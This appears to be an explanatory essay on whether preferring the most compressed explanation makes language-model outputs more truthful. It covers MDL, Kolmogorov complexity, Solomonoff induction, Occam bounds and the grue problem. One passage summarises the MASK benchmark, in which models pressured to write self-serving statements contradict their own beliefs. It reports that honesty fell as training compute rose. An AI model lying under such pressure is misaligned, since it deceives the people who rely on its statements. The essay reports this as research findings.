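# Does preferring the most compressed explanation make model outputs more truthful?

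## What it means to compress an explanation

Compressing data means writing it in fewer symbols, as when creating a zip file. This is possible only when the data has some regularity, which connects compression to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest of the explanations that fit the evidence equally well. If an explanation is a short way of writing down the evidence, its simplicity can be measured by the number of bits it takes.

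Many people hold that the shortest explanation of the data is the one most likely to be true. Some now apply this maxim to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to predict text, which is mathematically the same task as compressing it, but the models also produce false statements in fluent prose. Some people infer that the models would give more truthful answers if developers or users preferred whatever compresses best. Whether that is right depends on what is being compressed and what happens to the facts that don't fit the pattern.

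### Code length and prediction

A bit is the answer to one yes/no question. Three questions can identify one of eight equally likely outcomes, because each answer halves the remaining possibilities, so an outcome with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits to specify. In general, an event of probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is called its code length or description length. A fair coin toss takes 1 bit, a one-in-a-thousand event about 10, and an event with probability 0.98 about 0.03. Fractions of a bit make sense as averages, because a code can encode many events together in one long message.

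A code can have only a limited number of short codewords. If one event has the codeword 0, no other codeword may begin with 0, or a reader could not tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates the resulting constraint, Kraft's inequality, under which the sum of 2^(−length) over all codewords cannot exceed 1. Probabilities obey the same constraint, so every code corresponds to a set of probabilities and every set of probabilities to a code.

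It follows that a better predictor is a better compressor. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* introduces the subject with a sequence of 10,000 binary digits that has four times as many 0s as 1s. Encoding the sequence with a forecast that gives 0 and 1 equal chances takes 1 bit per digit, or 10,000 in total. A forecast that gives 0 a probability of 80% takes 0.32 bits for each 0 and 2.32 for each 1, about 7,200 in total. An overconfident forecast can do worse than equal chances. If it gives 0 a probability of 99%, each 0 takes almost no bits, but each 1 takes 6.6, and the total rises to about 13,400.

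A technique called arithmetic coding turns such forecasts into a string of bits. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with the four letters AIXI. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1. The model gives A a probability of 45%, so the encoder keeps the part from 0 to 0.45. After an A, the model gives I a probability of 60%, so the encoder keeps 60% of that part, from 0.09 to 0.36. It narrows the interval in the same way for the remaining letters, then writes out a binary fraction that lies inside the final interval, which takes seven binary digits for AIXI. More probable text leaves a wider interval, which takes fewer digits to locate. A decoder with the same model can recover the letters exactly from those digits.

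Language models supply the probabilities that this procedure needs. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability p to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to lower the average of −log₂ p for the tokens that came next. That average, the log-loss, is the training text's code length per token. Delétang and colleagues therefore describe current training as a "maximum-compression objective", and *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) notes that a model with a lower loss on some text will compress that text into fewer bits.

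With arithmetic coding, Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion weights, compressed a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, compared with 32.3% for the standard program gzip. Those figures leave out the size of the model. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 gigabytes, and when Delétang and colleagues included the model, the compressed file came to 14,008% of the original size. Training therefore lowers the number of bits needed to encode the training text for someone who already has the model. That text contains both true and false sentences, and the formula for its encoded length has no term for truth.

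### The shortest program and the two-part score

Code length as defined so far depends on somebody's probabilities. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently developed a measure that does not. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed general-purpose programming language, that prints the string and stops. One of Grünwald's sequences is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, and a one-line loop can print all 10,000 digits. For a sequence of 10,000 coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly contains the whole sequence and a command to print it. Kolmogorov complexity also captures patterns that everyday compression misses. A short program can generate any number of digits of π, but a zip program would find nothing to shorten in their binary form.

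No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, a second program could use it to measure all strings in order and print the first whose complexity is at least a billion bits. This second program would be short, because it needs only the measuring program, a loop and the number one billion, which takes about 30 bits to write. Unless the measuring program is itself enormous, in which case a larger number than a billion will do, a short program would print a string that by definition has no short program. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (Vitányi, 2020) gives the formal version, in which the assumption forces a number m to be no greater than its own logarithm plus a constant.

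We can still approximate the value from above by running every program up to a certain length for a limited time, noting the shortest that prints the string, and then repeating this with more time. The estimate never rises and eventually becomes exact, but we can't tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. The size of a zip file also gives an upper bound. Vitányi is willing to assume that a good compressor comes close for ordinary data, on the grounds that such data contain few disguised mathematical constructions like π. This assumption has not been proven.

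Statisticians who want a usable rule therefore restrict the language and split the description in two. This is the minimum description length principle, or MDL, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards. For a hypothesis H and data D the score is

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) the number needed to state the data for a reader who already has it. The rule is to choose the hypothesis with the lowest total. Grünwald's standard case is a curve through scattered points. A straight line is cheap to state but leaves large deviations to write down, while a curve that wriggles through every point leaves no deviations and costs a great deal to state. The lowest total usually belongs to a fairly simple curve that misses most points by a little. Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, writes the same score in the language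 of Kolmogorov complexity, as K(P) − log P(x): the length of the shortest program for a probability model P, plus the code length of the data x under that model.

The hypothesis determines the second term, but the first also depends on the code chosen for hypotheses. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that many codes are possible for neural networks, and that the choice determines which solutions count as simple.

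### A rule with exceptions

Suppose a list of 1,000 bird species records for each one whether it can fly. Written out as yes or no, the list costs 1,000 bits. Now suppose that 980 of the species can fly and 20 cannot, and that stating the rule "every species on the list can fly" takes 50 bits. To name one exception is to pick out one species in a thousand, at about 10 bits, so the 20 exceptions cost 200 and the whole description comes to about 250. It is a quarter of the original length and every entry is still right. (A cleverer code, which saves bits by ignoring the order of the exceptions, gets below 200.)

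A second rule might shorten the description further. If eight of the flightless species are penguins, "penguins cannot fly" might take 30 bits and replace 80 bits of exceptions. Here, searching for a shorter description reveals a real fact about birds, which is why compression appeals to its advocates as a guide to truth. The kakapo, a flightless parrot, must still be listed as an exception at full length, because nobody can infer its flightlessness from these rules or the other entries.

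If we drop the exceptions altogether, the description shrinks to 50 bits, the shortest yet, but 20 of its 1,000 statements are now false. The description states them in the same way and as confidently as the 980 true ones, and nothing in it shows which are false. Minimizing the two-part score would never lead to this step, because L(D | H) includes the bits needed to encode the exceptions. Someone would drop them only if they minimized L(H) alone or had a fixed limit on bits that was too small to include them.

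The 250-bit description is lossless, meaning that a reader can recover the original from it exactly, while the 50-bit description is lossy. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a study of how far text written by language models can be compressed, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out that lossless methods can be judged by the size of the result alone, but lossy methods need at least one more measure, which is how much of the meaning survives. This is easy to measure for the bird list by counting the wrong entries. It is harder for free text, so researchers often ask the same questions about the original and the shortened version and compare the answers.

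A lossy explanation can still be true, though. "The rule holds for 980 of the 1,000 species" takes about 60 bits, 10 more than the rule alone, and gives the number of exceptions without identifying them. Much of the trouble with lossy compression comes from leaving out this kind of qualification.

### Three things to compress

The preference for the most compressed explanation can apply to a trained model, a set of answers, or a single output, and improving the compression of one can worsen that of another.

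A compressed model is one whose weights have a short description, though usage varies. Yang and colleagues observe that one line of research measures the information in the weights and another the information in the network's internal representations of its inputs. Their own measure estimates a model's description length without writing out the weights. It involves a sender and a receiver who both have a set of photographs, an untrained network and a training procedure. The sender transmits the photographs' labels in blocks, coding each block with the network as trained on the earlier ones, and the receiver repeats the training after every block. At the end the receiver has all the labels and the trained network, although the sender transmitted only labels. The estimate is the number of bits sent beyond what the finished network would need to encode the same labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100,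 two standard collections of small labelled photographs, this excess had a correlation above 0.9 with the networks' generalization error, which concerns how they perform on photographs they were not trained on. That is good evidence that compressed models predict better, but they are predicting further labels from the same source, so a mistake that runs through the whole source counts as a correct label.

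The description length of a set of answers is minus the log-probability that a model gives to the whole set. In the bird example, a forecaster who knows the rule but none of the exceptions gives "can fly" a probability of 98% for each species. Encoding the true list then takes about 141 bits, most of them for the 20 flightless species. A list on which every species flies takes only 29 bits, so the list with errors is more compressible than the true one.

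The more probable a model considers an output, the shorter its code, so a single output is compressed when the model gives it a high probability. When the forecaster who knows only the rule is asked about the kakapo, "yes" takes 0.03 bits and "no" takes 5.6, so preferring the shorter code gives the wrong answer. In a model that had stored the exception, "no" would have the shorter code, and the same preference would give the right answer. The most probable output is therefore always true only in the larger model, which takes 250 bits. Advice about which outputs to prefer is of little use unless we know what the model has stored.

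Code length also differs from length in words. A fifty-word passage that a model has memorized, with each next word predicted at 93% probability, takes about 5 bits to encode, while a seven-digit telephone number absent from its training data takes 23. Rinberg and colleagues tried both kinds of shortening on model-written answers. When they generated ten candidates and kept the most compressible, the compressed size fell only from 7.3% of the original to 6.3%. When they asked for a succinct rewrite, it fell to between 3.4% and 3.9%. Keeping the most compressible candidate did not reduce the quality of answers on a coding benchmark and a mathematics benchmark, but this does not show that it improves them.

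The probability of a sentence can also differ from the probability of the claim it makes, because the same claim can be worded in several ways. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which have the same meaning but separate probabilities. Suppose a model assigns 60% to the right answer, split evenly over four wordings at 15% each, and 20% to a wrong answer with only one wording. The most probable output is then wrong, even though the right answer is three times as probable as the wrong one.

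### Truthful, honest, calibrated, confabulated

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, distinguish truthfulness from honesty. A system is truthful if what it says is true, and honest if what it says matches what it believes. Truthfulness can be checked against the facts, but checking honesty requires some account of what the model believes. For practical purposes, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when asked neutrally. They then pressure the model to say otherwise, for instance by having it write a press statement for someone who would benefit from the falsehood, and count statements that contradict its belief as lies.

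Across the 27 models in Ren and colleagues' data, training computation had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the accuracy of beliefs and of −0.60 with honesty. More computation generally lowers the loss, which means better compression, so the result suggests that compression can improve what a model would answer to a neutral question without improving what it says under pressure. This evidence is only suggestive because the companies also fine-tune their models differently, and Ren and colleagues attribute differences in honesty largely to such choices.

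A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match the real frequencies, so four in five of the claims it makes at 80% are true. Calibration is directly linked to code length, because a fixed forecast gives the shortest code on average when it equals the real frequency, as the 80% forecast did for the sequence with four 0s to every 1. A calibrated forecaster can still say false things. The one that gives every bird a 98% chance of flying is perfectly calibrated over the list, but if it has to answer yes or no for each bird, it will be wrong about 20 of them.

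A confabulation is a false statement that a model produces fluently and confidently. Most papers call it hallucination. NIST, the American standards institute, adopted "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on generative AI and describes it as a natural result of building systems that approximate the statistics of their training data. Farquhar and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one, depending only on the random seed. Their definition excludes errors that a model repeats every time because its training data contained a common misconception. The broad sense suits a question about truth, since both kinds of answer are false, but the difference matters for compression. Arbitrary errors divide the probability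 among many answers, so each tends to have a long code, while a misconception that the model has learned well has a short one.

### Four views

There are four views on whether compression favours truth. The first is that brevity is evidence of truth, because there are few short hypotheses and a false one is unlikely to fit a large body of data by luck. Solomonoff's prior, which halves a hypothesis's weight with every extra bit, is the classic expression of this view. The second is that a hypothesis is short only in some language and under some assumptions, so brevity favours truth only if those were well chosen. The third is that a language model's evidence is human writing, and the simplest account of human writing describes what people say, including popular errors. The fourth, and least favourable to compression, is that compression itself causes confident falsehoods, because a model without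 room for every patternless fact will apply the general rule when it meets an exception.

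## The case that shorter explanations are more likely to be right

The case for treating brevity as evidence of truth is that there are far fewer short explanations than long ones, so fewer of them can fit the evidence by luck. For example, there are 1,024 strings of 10 bits and about 10^30 strings of 100 bits. Ray Solomonoff built a method of prediction on this idea, and computer scientists later used it to bound the errors of a learned rule.

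### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the prior probability of a sequence on the lengths of the programs that produce it. Imagine a computer that reads its program one bit at a time while somebody tosses a coin to decide each bit. Any particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). The universal probability of a string x is the probability that the output of such a random program begins with x:

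M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length(p)) over all programs p whose output begins with x.

The universal probability of a string x is a sum over the programs that produce x, in which each extra bit halves a program's contribution. To avoid double counting, the sum leaves out any program that would still produce x without its last bit. The probability that the next bit is a 1 is the universal probability of x followed by 1, divided by that of x alone.

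The halving may look like a preference that Solomonoff put in by hand. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, derive it from indifference instead. They start by treating all programs of some great length as equally probable. Many of these are short programs followed by padding that has no effect on the output, and the shorter the program, the more ways there are to pad it. Among strings of 20 bits, a 5-bit program appears 32,768 times and a 15-bit program only 32 times. Short programs therefore get more weight although every string started with the same amount. (Which programs are short still depends on the programming language.)

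Up to a constant factor, M is also a weighted average of every predictor that a program can express, with weight 2^(−ℓ) for a predictor whose program takes ℓ bits. Delétang and colleagues show in two lines why no computable rival can beat this mixture by much. If a rival q gives the data probability q(x), the average contains the term 2^(−ℓ) q(x), and none of the other terms is negative. So

M(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) q(x), and therefore −log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ q(x) + ℓ.

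The mixture's code for the data is longer than the rival's by at most the length of the rival's program, no matter how much data there is. If a weather forecaster's method takes 5,000 bits to write down, the forecaster's code for the entire weather record can be at most 5,000 bits shorter than the mixture's.

Suppose nothing is random and a 1,000-bit program prints the binary digits of π. The program predicts every digit with certainty, so its code length for the digits is zero and the mixture's is at most 1,000 bits. Whenever the mixture gives the correct digit a probability of one half or less, that digit adds at least one bit to the mixture's code length. Someone who always bets on the digit with the higher probability under the mixture will therefore lose at most 1,000 of the first billion bets, compared with about 500 million for someone who guesses by tossing a coin.

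For sources that involve chance, Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates a theorem that he published in 1978. Let μ be the process that generates the data and K(μ) the length of the shortest program for it. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the mixture gives to a 1 and the probability under μ, and square it. Up to a constant that does not depend on the data, the expected total of these squares is at most

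(ln 2 / 2) × K(μ),

or about 0.35 for each bit of complexity. The proof uses the inequality above. The mixture's expected extra code length is at most K(μ) bits in total, and at each step the squared difference is at most ln 2 / 2 times the extra bits. For a process of 1,000 bits the total is about 347. A forecast that is off by more than 0.1 adds at least 0.01 to it, so we should expect fewer than 35,000 such forecasts even in an endless sequence.

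The mixture also handles exceptions sensibly. After n black ravens and no others, it still gives a small probability to the next raven being another colour. Rathmanner and Hutter show that, for a sequence this simple, the probability is about 2^(−K(n)), where K(n) is the complexity of the number n. This is because "black until raven n" takes more bits to describe than "always black", and the difference is roughly the number of bits needed to describe n. One million takes fewer bits to describe than 982,093, so the mixture gives an exception a slightly higher probability after a million black ravens than after 982,093.

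The theorem concerns μ, the process that generates the data. Solomonoff extends it to pairs of questions and answers, the case closest to a chatbot. If k bits suffice to describe the process that produced the answers, the expected total squared error over all the symbols of all the answers is less than k ln 2. One of his examples pairs descriptions of mushrooms with the labels "edible" and "poisonous". The theorem guarantees low error in predicting further answers from the same source, so the predictions converge on that source's labels, whether it is a good mycologist or a guidebook that lists the death cap as edible.

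A change of subject also loosens the bound. Solomonoff considers a system that has answered many algebra questions and then gets one about linguistics. A process that can answer both has a longer description than one that can answer only the algebra questions, so k rises and the theorem allows large errors until the system has received enough linguistics examples.

### The Occam bound

Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor, because it is incomputable, but a more practical result applies to rules that someone has actually found. Anselm Blumer and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any efficient method for finding a nearly minimal hypothesis that fits the observations is also a method of learning. By Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, which they used, the hypothesis must, with high probability, make few errors on new examples.

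In a simple version of the argument, we have m examples drawn independently from one source and a rule that labels all of them correctly. The rule takes L bits to state in a code we fixed before seeing the examples. We call a rule bad if its error rate on new examples from that source is above ε.

A given bad rule labels one random example correctly with probability below 1 − ε, and all m of them with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most 2^L rules of L bits. Even if all of them were bad, the probability that at least one would pass by luck is no more than the sum of their separate probabilities, 2^L × e^(−εm). This step is called the union bound. Setting the result equal to a tolerable probability of failure d and solving for ε gives

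ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / m.

With probability at least 1 − d, the rule's error rate on new examples is no higher than this.

With 10,000 examples and a failure probability of 1%, a rule of 100 bits has an error rate of at most 0.74%. A rule of that length can contain nine conditions, each of which picks one of 1,000 attributes (10 bits) and specifies whether it must be present or absent (1 bit). For a rule of 10,000 bits, the bound is 69%, which is useless for a yes/no question because random guessing has an error rate of 50%. The bound can't be useful at that length because 10,000 bits are enough to list all 10,000 labels, and a rule that does so may be no help in predicting new ones.

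The rule need not be the shortest possible, which is often computationally hard to find. In their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani prove a general version in which the rule's length only has to grow more slowly than the amount of data. If it grows with the square root of the number of examples, enough data will make the error as low as we like. Under their lemma for rules that miss a few examples, we could still be 99% confident that our 100-bit rule's error rate was below 12% even if it got almost 6% of the 10,000 examples wrong.

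Kearns and Vazirani call the theorem a justification of Occam's principle "in a restricted setting". It assumes that new examples come from the same source as the old ones, and it limits a rule's error rate but not which cases the rule gets wrong. If 2% of birds are flightless, a rule with a 2% error rate may be wrong about all of them. A long rule may still be true, but fitting the data is weaker evidence for it. The proof depends only on the number of rules, so it works for any 2^L rules chosen in advance. Which rules benefit therefore depends on the choice of code.

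### Why lies might cost extra bits

Rissanen's MDL rule applies the same idea to choosing a single explanation. It picks the hypothesis that minimizes the bits needed to describe the hypothesis plus the bits needed to describe the data given the hypothesis. This penalizes explanations that fit only because the data was written into them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Occam's Razor* gives the example of a coin that lands HTTHHT. The hypothesis that the coin is fair gives this result a probability of 1/64, while the hypothesis that the coin had to land HTTHHT gives it a probability of 1. The second hypothesis fits 64 times better, but storing the sequence takes six more bits, which lowers its prior 64-fold, so the two effects cancel.

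Many people extend this reasoning to lies. Suppose a bridge opened in 1937 and someone claims it opened in 1950. The archive holds toll accounts from 1938, a photograph of lorries crossing in 1940 and a report of an accident on the bridge in 1941. The true date accounts for all three. The false date requires assuming that the accounts were forged, the photograph's caption is wrong and the accident happened on another bridge with the same name. If each assumption takes 20 bits to describe, the false history is 60 bits longer, and a simplicity prior gives it about 10^18 times less weight. Every further record to explain away adds more bits. Treating the records as unexplained coincidences doesn't help, because the bits left out of the hypothesis are then needed to encode the data, and the total stays high.

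Rathmanner and Hutter make this point formally, but about patched theories rather than lies. A hypothesis that accounts for the evidence E simply by containing it must be at least as complex as E, so the hypothesis has a tiny prior weight when E is complex. Their example is the Earth-centred model of the planets, to which astronomers added epicycles (circles upon circles) until Copernicus proposed a more elegant model. But Copernicus also used circular orbits and epicycles, and the large simplification came later, with Kepler's ellipses.

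The argument works well when a claim has many connections to other evidence in the data. It gives no help with a patternless fact. A false seven-digit telephone number takes 23 bits, the same as the true one, and if nothing else in the data depends on the number, no extra bits are needed to explain away conflicts. The argument also gives little help against a consistent falsehood. If a forger moved every date in the archive forward by 13 years, describing the change would take only a few bits, however many records there were. The distinction between falsehoods that conflict with the rest of the data and those that don't is central to the experiments on contradictory training data described later.

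### Language models as general compressors

A trained language model is far from a short program; Chinchilla 70B's weights take up 140 gigabytes. The case for treating it as a good compressor starts with an experiment on kinds of data it was not trained on. Delétang and colleagues gave Chinchilla, which was trained mainly on text, a gigabyte of small greyscale image patches and a gigabyte of recorded speech, both split into pieces of 2,048 bytes. The weights stayed fixed, so the model could adapt to each piece only by using its earlier bytes to predict the later ones.

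Chinchilla compressed the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, not counting the size of the model itself. (The paper's abstract gives lower figures, 43.4% and 16.4%.) PNG, a format designed for images, reached 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reached 30.3%. Much smaller models trained only on Wikipedia expanded the images to between 185% and 216% of their original size. Advocates of compression take Chinchilla's result as a sign that large models learn ways of finding patterns that work well beyond text.

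Later results on audio show that this ability is not fully general. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same method to recordings of music, speech and animal sounds, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. FLAC compressed the recordings better in nearly every case. Both exceptions involved audio reduced to 8 bits per sample. The larger model often did worse than the smaller one.

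All these figures are about predicting the next piece of existing data. Generating new data is a different task, and Delétang and colleagues note that there is no strong theoretical guarantee that a model that compresses well will also generate well. Small errors often accumulate when a model continues its own output. In their test, Chinchilla's continuations of photographs looked plausible at first but got worse as they grew longer.

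### Does training approximate Solomonoff induction?

*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) claims a direct link between language models and Solomonoff's theory. For any text x, Wan and Mei construct a program that prints it. The program contains the model, the text in arithmetic code, the number of decoding steps and a random seed with which the model can write a continuation. They then add up 2^(−program length) over all possible seeds. Solomonoff's sum, M(x), includes these programs, so their total cannot exceed it. Training shortens the coded text, which raises the total towards M(x). Their second theorem is that the model's next-token probabilities approximate Solomonoff's, once a factor common to every token cancels out.

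The construction does not count the model's weights, which is a large gap. Because the weights stay fixed after training, Wan and Mei build them into the reference machine, the computer on which program length is measured. For Chinchilla, this removes about 1.1 trillion bits from the length of every program. Changing the machine alters Solomonoff's bound only by a constant, but a constant of 1.1 trillion bits would allow a total squared error of almost 400 billion.

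The inequality is also easy to satisfy. If we built gzip into the machine instead of the language model, its compressed files would also give a total below M(x), and that total would rise as the files got shorter. Neither theorem shows how close a trained model comes to the ideal. A language model would probably need about one bit for each binary digit of π that it hasn't memorized, while the shortest program that produces the digits hardly grows as more are added.

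Wan and Mei also tested a practical suggestion, which was to choose worked examples for a prompt from those on which the model had been least confident of the right answer. On tasks such as detecting spam and sorting news, this gave better results than choosing examples on which it had been confident, particularly with smaller models. The result is useful, but someone who doesn't believe in Solomonoff induction could also expect a model to learn more from examples it finds difficult.

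Other researchers dispute the link between Solomonoff's theory and language models. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) starts from the theory but finds no general mathematical equivalence between Solomonoff's predictor and a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that language models are lossy compressors in Shannon's sense and do not estimate Solomonoff induction.

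No computable predictor can have the full guarantee. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026), which is favorable to Solomonoff's approach, gives the classic reason. For any predictor that a computer can run, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. The predictor will do badly on this sequence forever. But the program is hardly longer than the predictor itself, so Solomonoff's mixture would eventually learn the sequence.

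A good approximation can still keep part of the guarantee. According to *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026), predictors close enough to the ideal mixture have a bounded total squared error. For squared Hellinger error, another common way of comparing probabilities, though, the paper gives a counterexample with only two possible sources, in which no fixed multiple of a predictor's distance from the mixture limits the extra error. To apply the squared-error result to a language model, one would first have to show that the model is close enough to the mixture, and Wan and Mei's theorems do not show this.

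### Networks that favour simple functions

Large neural networks often do well on new photographs, even though the Occam bound doesn't guarantee that they will. A network with a million weights of 16 bits each takes 16 million bits to write down. If it labels 50,000 training photographs correctly, the bound limits its error rate on new ones to about 22,000%, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100%. One explanation for the networks' success is that they compute functions much simpler than their size would allow.

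Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave evidence for this in 2019 by setting an untrained network's weights at random and recording which function the network computed. Many settings of the weights give the same function, and a simple function had far more settings than a complex one. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, much as in Solomonoff's prior. But the experiment did not show that the preference for simplicity is why trained networks do well, because the researchers had no good way to vary it.

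In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied functions that take seven yes/no inputs and return yes or no. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2^128, or about 3 × 10^38, such functions. To estimate a function's complexity, they wrote its 128 answers in a row and measured how well a method related to zip could compress them. They used networks whose preference for simple functions weakens as the spread of the random starting weights increases. They trained these networks on 64 of the combinations until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64.

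About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any 64 training answers, and a learner that picked one of these at random did no better than chance on the remaining inputs. Networks with the strong preference did well when the true function was simple. Those with the weaker preference did significantly worse, even though they made the simplest functions about 10^25 times as probable as the average one. Mingard and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. To offset that growth, a preference for simplicity has to halve the probability of each function with each extra bit. The strong preference did this, but the weaker one did not, so complex functions were still more likely overall because there were so many of them. The abstract of the journal version, *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), describes the preference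 as one that "exactly counteracts" the growth in numbers.

Mingard and colleagues connected this to the Occam bound in a further experiment, in which they set a ceiling on complexity and discarded every learned function above it. When the ceiling was lower than the complexity of the true function, the learners usually could not fit the training data. Above that level, the random learner's error grew linearly with the ceiling, as the bound would suggest, because each extra bit doubled the number of candidates. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, because it seldom learned complex functions even when the ceiling allowed them.

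This is good evidence that the preference for simplicity matters, since varying it changed the results, but it comes from very small problems. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) cites later work that found a similar skew towards simple functions in other networks with random weights. The benefit also depends on the world being simple in the right way. All the networks did poorly when the true function was very complex, and no learner does better than another on average across all possible functions.

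A function with a short program is also not always easy for a network to learn. A parity function reports whether an odd number of certain inputs are "yes". It takes one sentence to state, but knowing all but one of those inputs gives no hint of the answer, and such functions are hard for networks to learn. *Sometimes less is more* (2026), a study of parity with noisy data, describes related work in which Transformers favoured simplicity so strongly that researchers could construct noisy datasets from which the models failed to learn. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a philosophical paper, points out that every predictor favours simplicity under some way of measuring description length.

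Even where the strong preference for simplicity helped most, it tended to err toward functions that were too simple. In the seven-input experiments, Mingard and colleagues trained the same network from 1,000 random starting points for each of three true functions. The function the network reached most often fitted all 64 training answers but was typically simpler than the true one.

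## The objection that simplicity depends on the language and the assumptions

Mingard and colleagues measured the simplicity of a function with a compression method related to the one in zip programs. They report similar results with other measures, but another compressor could have ranked some of the functions differently. Sceptics argue from choices like this that a hypothesis is short only in a particular language, so anyone who picks a language has already decided which hypotheses to favour.

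### Two languages that disagree

The standard example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call a thing "grue" if it is green before 2030 and blue from then on, and "bleen" if it is blue before 2030 and green from then on. The hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit every emerald examined so far equally well. They differ only on what color emeralds will be from 2030 on.

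In English, "green" is a basic word and "grue" needs a definition. Now imagine a language, Gruish, in which "grue" and "bleen" are the basic words. Its speakers have to define "green" as "grue before 2030 and bleen from then on". If a definition takes 25 bits, the code lengths might be:

| Hypothesis | Bits in English | Bits in Gruish |
|---|---|---|
| All emeralds are green | 20 | 45 |
| All emeralds are grue | 45 | 20 |

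An English speaker with a simplicity prior therefore considers the green hypothesis about 34 million times as probable as the grue one. A Gruish speaker with a simplicity prior favors the grue hypothesis by the same factor. Defining "green" in Gruish requires mentioning a date, so the date in the English definition of "grue" doesn't show that "grue" is artificial.

*Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation* (Kelly, 2005) applies the example to a laboratory instrument. A simplicity prior favours emeralds that stay green if the instrument records green as 0 and blue as 1, but favours emeralds that turn blue if it records grue and bleen instead. Kelly concludes that because this preference depends on how someone labelled the data, it cannot indicate what is true of emeralds.

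The usual answer is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each discovered. For any two general-purpose languages A and B there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where K_A(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in language A. The reason is that a program in A can start with an interpreter for B and continue with the shortest B program. The interpreter has a fixed length, however long x is. In the emerald example the definition does the interpreter's job, and c is 25 bits.

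The theorem limits how much each length can change, but the gap between two hypotheses can change by up to twice that limit. Here it went from 25 bits in favour of green to 25 bits against. For a finite list of hypotheses, we can produce any ranking we like by designing a language that gives our favourite the codeword 0, the next 10, the one after that 110, and so on. As Kelly points out, "add one" could be coded as a single 0 for one interpreter and some very complicated function could take a million digits, while for another interpreter the lengths could be reversed.

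It also matters whether we choose the languages or the sequence first. If we fix two languages and then consider longer and longer sequences, the difference per symbol shrinks to zero. But *Solomonoff induction* explains that if we fix the sequence first, we can then choose languages that make the difference as large as we like. Someone who asks whether a particular claim is true is in the second situation.

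Defenders reply that the languages people use differ by modest constants. Suppose an interpreter for either of two programming languages takes 100,000 bits to write in the other. The languages can't disagree about which of two hypotheses is shorter if the lengths differ by more than 200,000 bits in one of them. That is little compared with the 8 billion bits in a gigabyte of data, and the gap between hypotheses grows as evidence accumulates. In the earlier example of the bridge, each archive record added 20 bits to the false history, so with more than 10,000 records both languages would favour the true date. With the three records in the example, the gap was only 60 bits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee agreement. Two ordinary languages would probably still agree about the bridge, but that is because people designed both to describe the same world.

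According to Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016), Solomonoff long regarded the dependence on a reference machine as a serious flaw and looked for an objective choice of machine. He later accepted the choice as a subjective part of one's prior information.

With a language model, the model's probabilities determine how long each answer's code is, and those probabilities depend on its design and training text. Two models can therefore give the shorter code to different answers, and the invariance theorem gives no reason to trust one model over the other.

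### What the Occam bound rewards

The proof of the Occam bound depends only on the number of rules, and Kelly notes that the same reasoning would work for a small set of very long rules. So the bound may not avoid this problem, even though it involves no prior probabilities.

For example, suppose we write down 1,000 rules of a million bits each before seeing any data. If one of them labels all 10,000 examples correctly, we can be 99% confident that its error rate on new examples is at most 0.12%. For a rule from the full set of 100-bit rules, the limit was 0.74%. The longer rules get the better guarantee because there are fewer of them. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* makes the same point with programs numbered by primes, and adds that a random selection of numbers would work as well.

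If someone chose 1,000 rules arbitrarily, almost certainly none would fit. The bound is tighter when someone commits to fewer hypotheses in advance and then finds one that fits. It gives no reason to expect that a short rule will fit.

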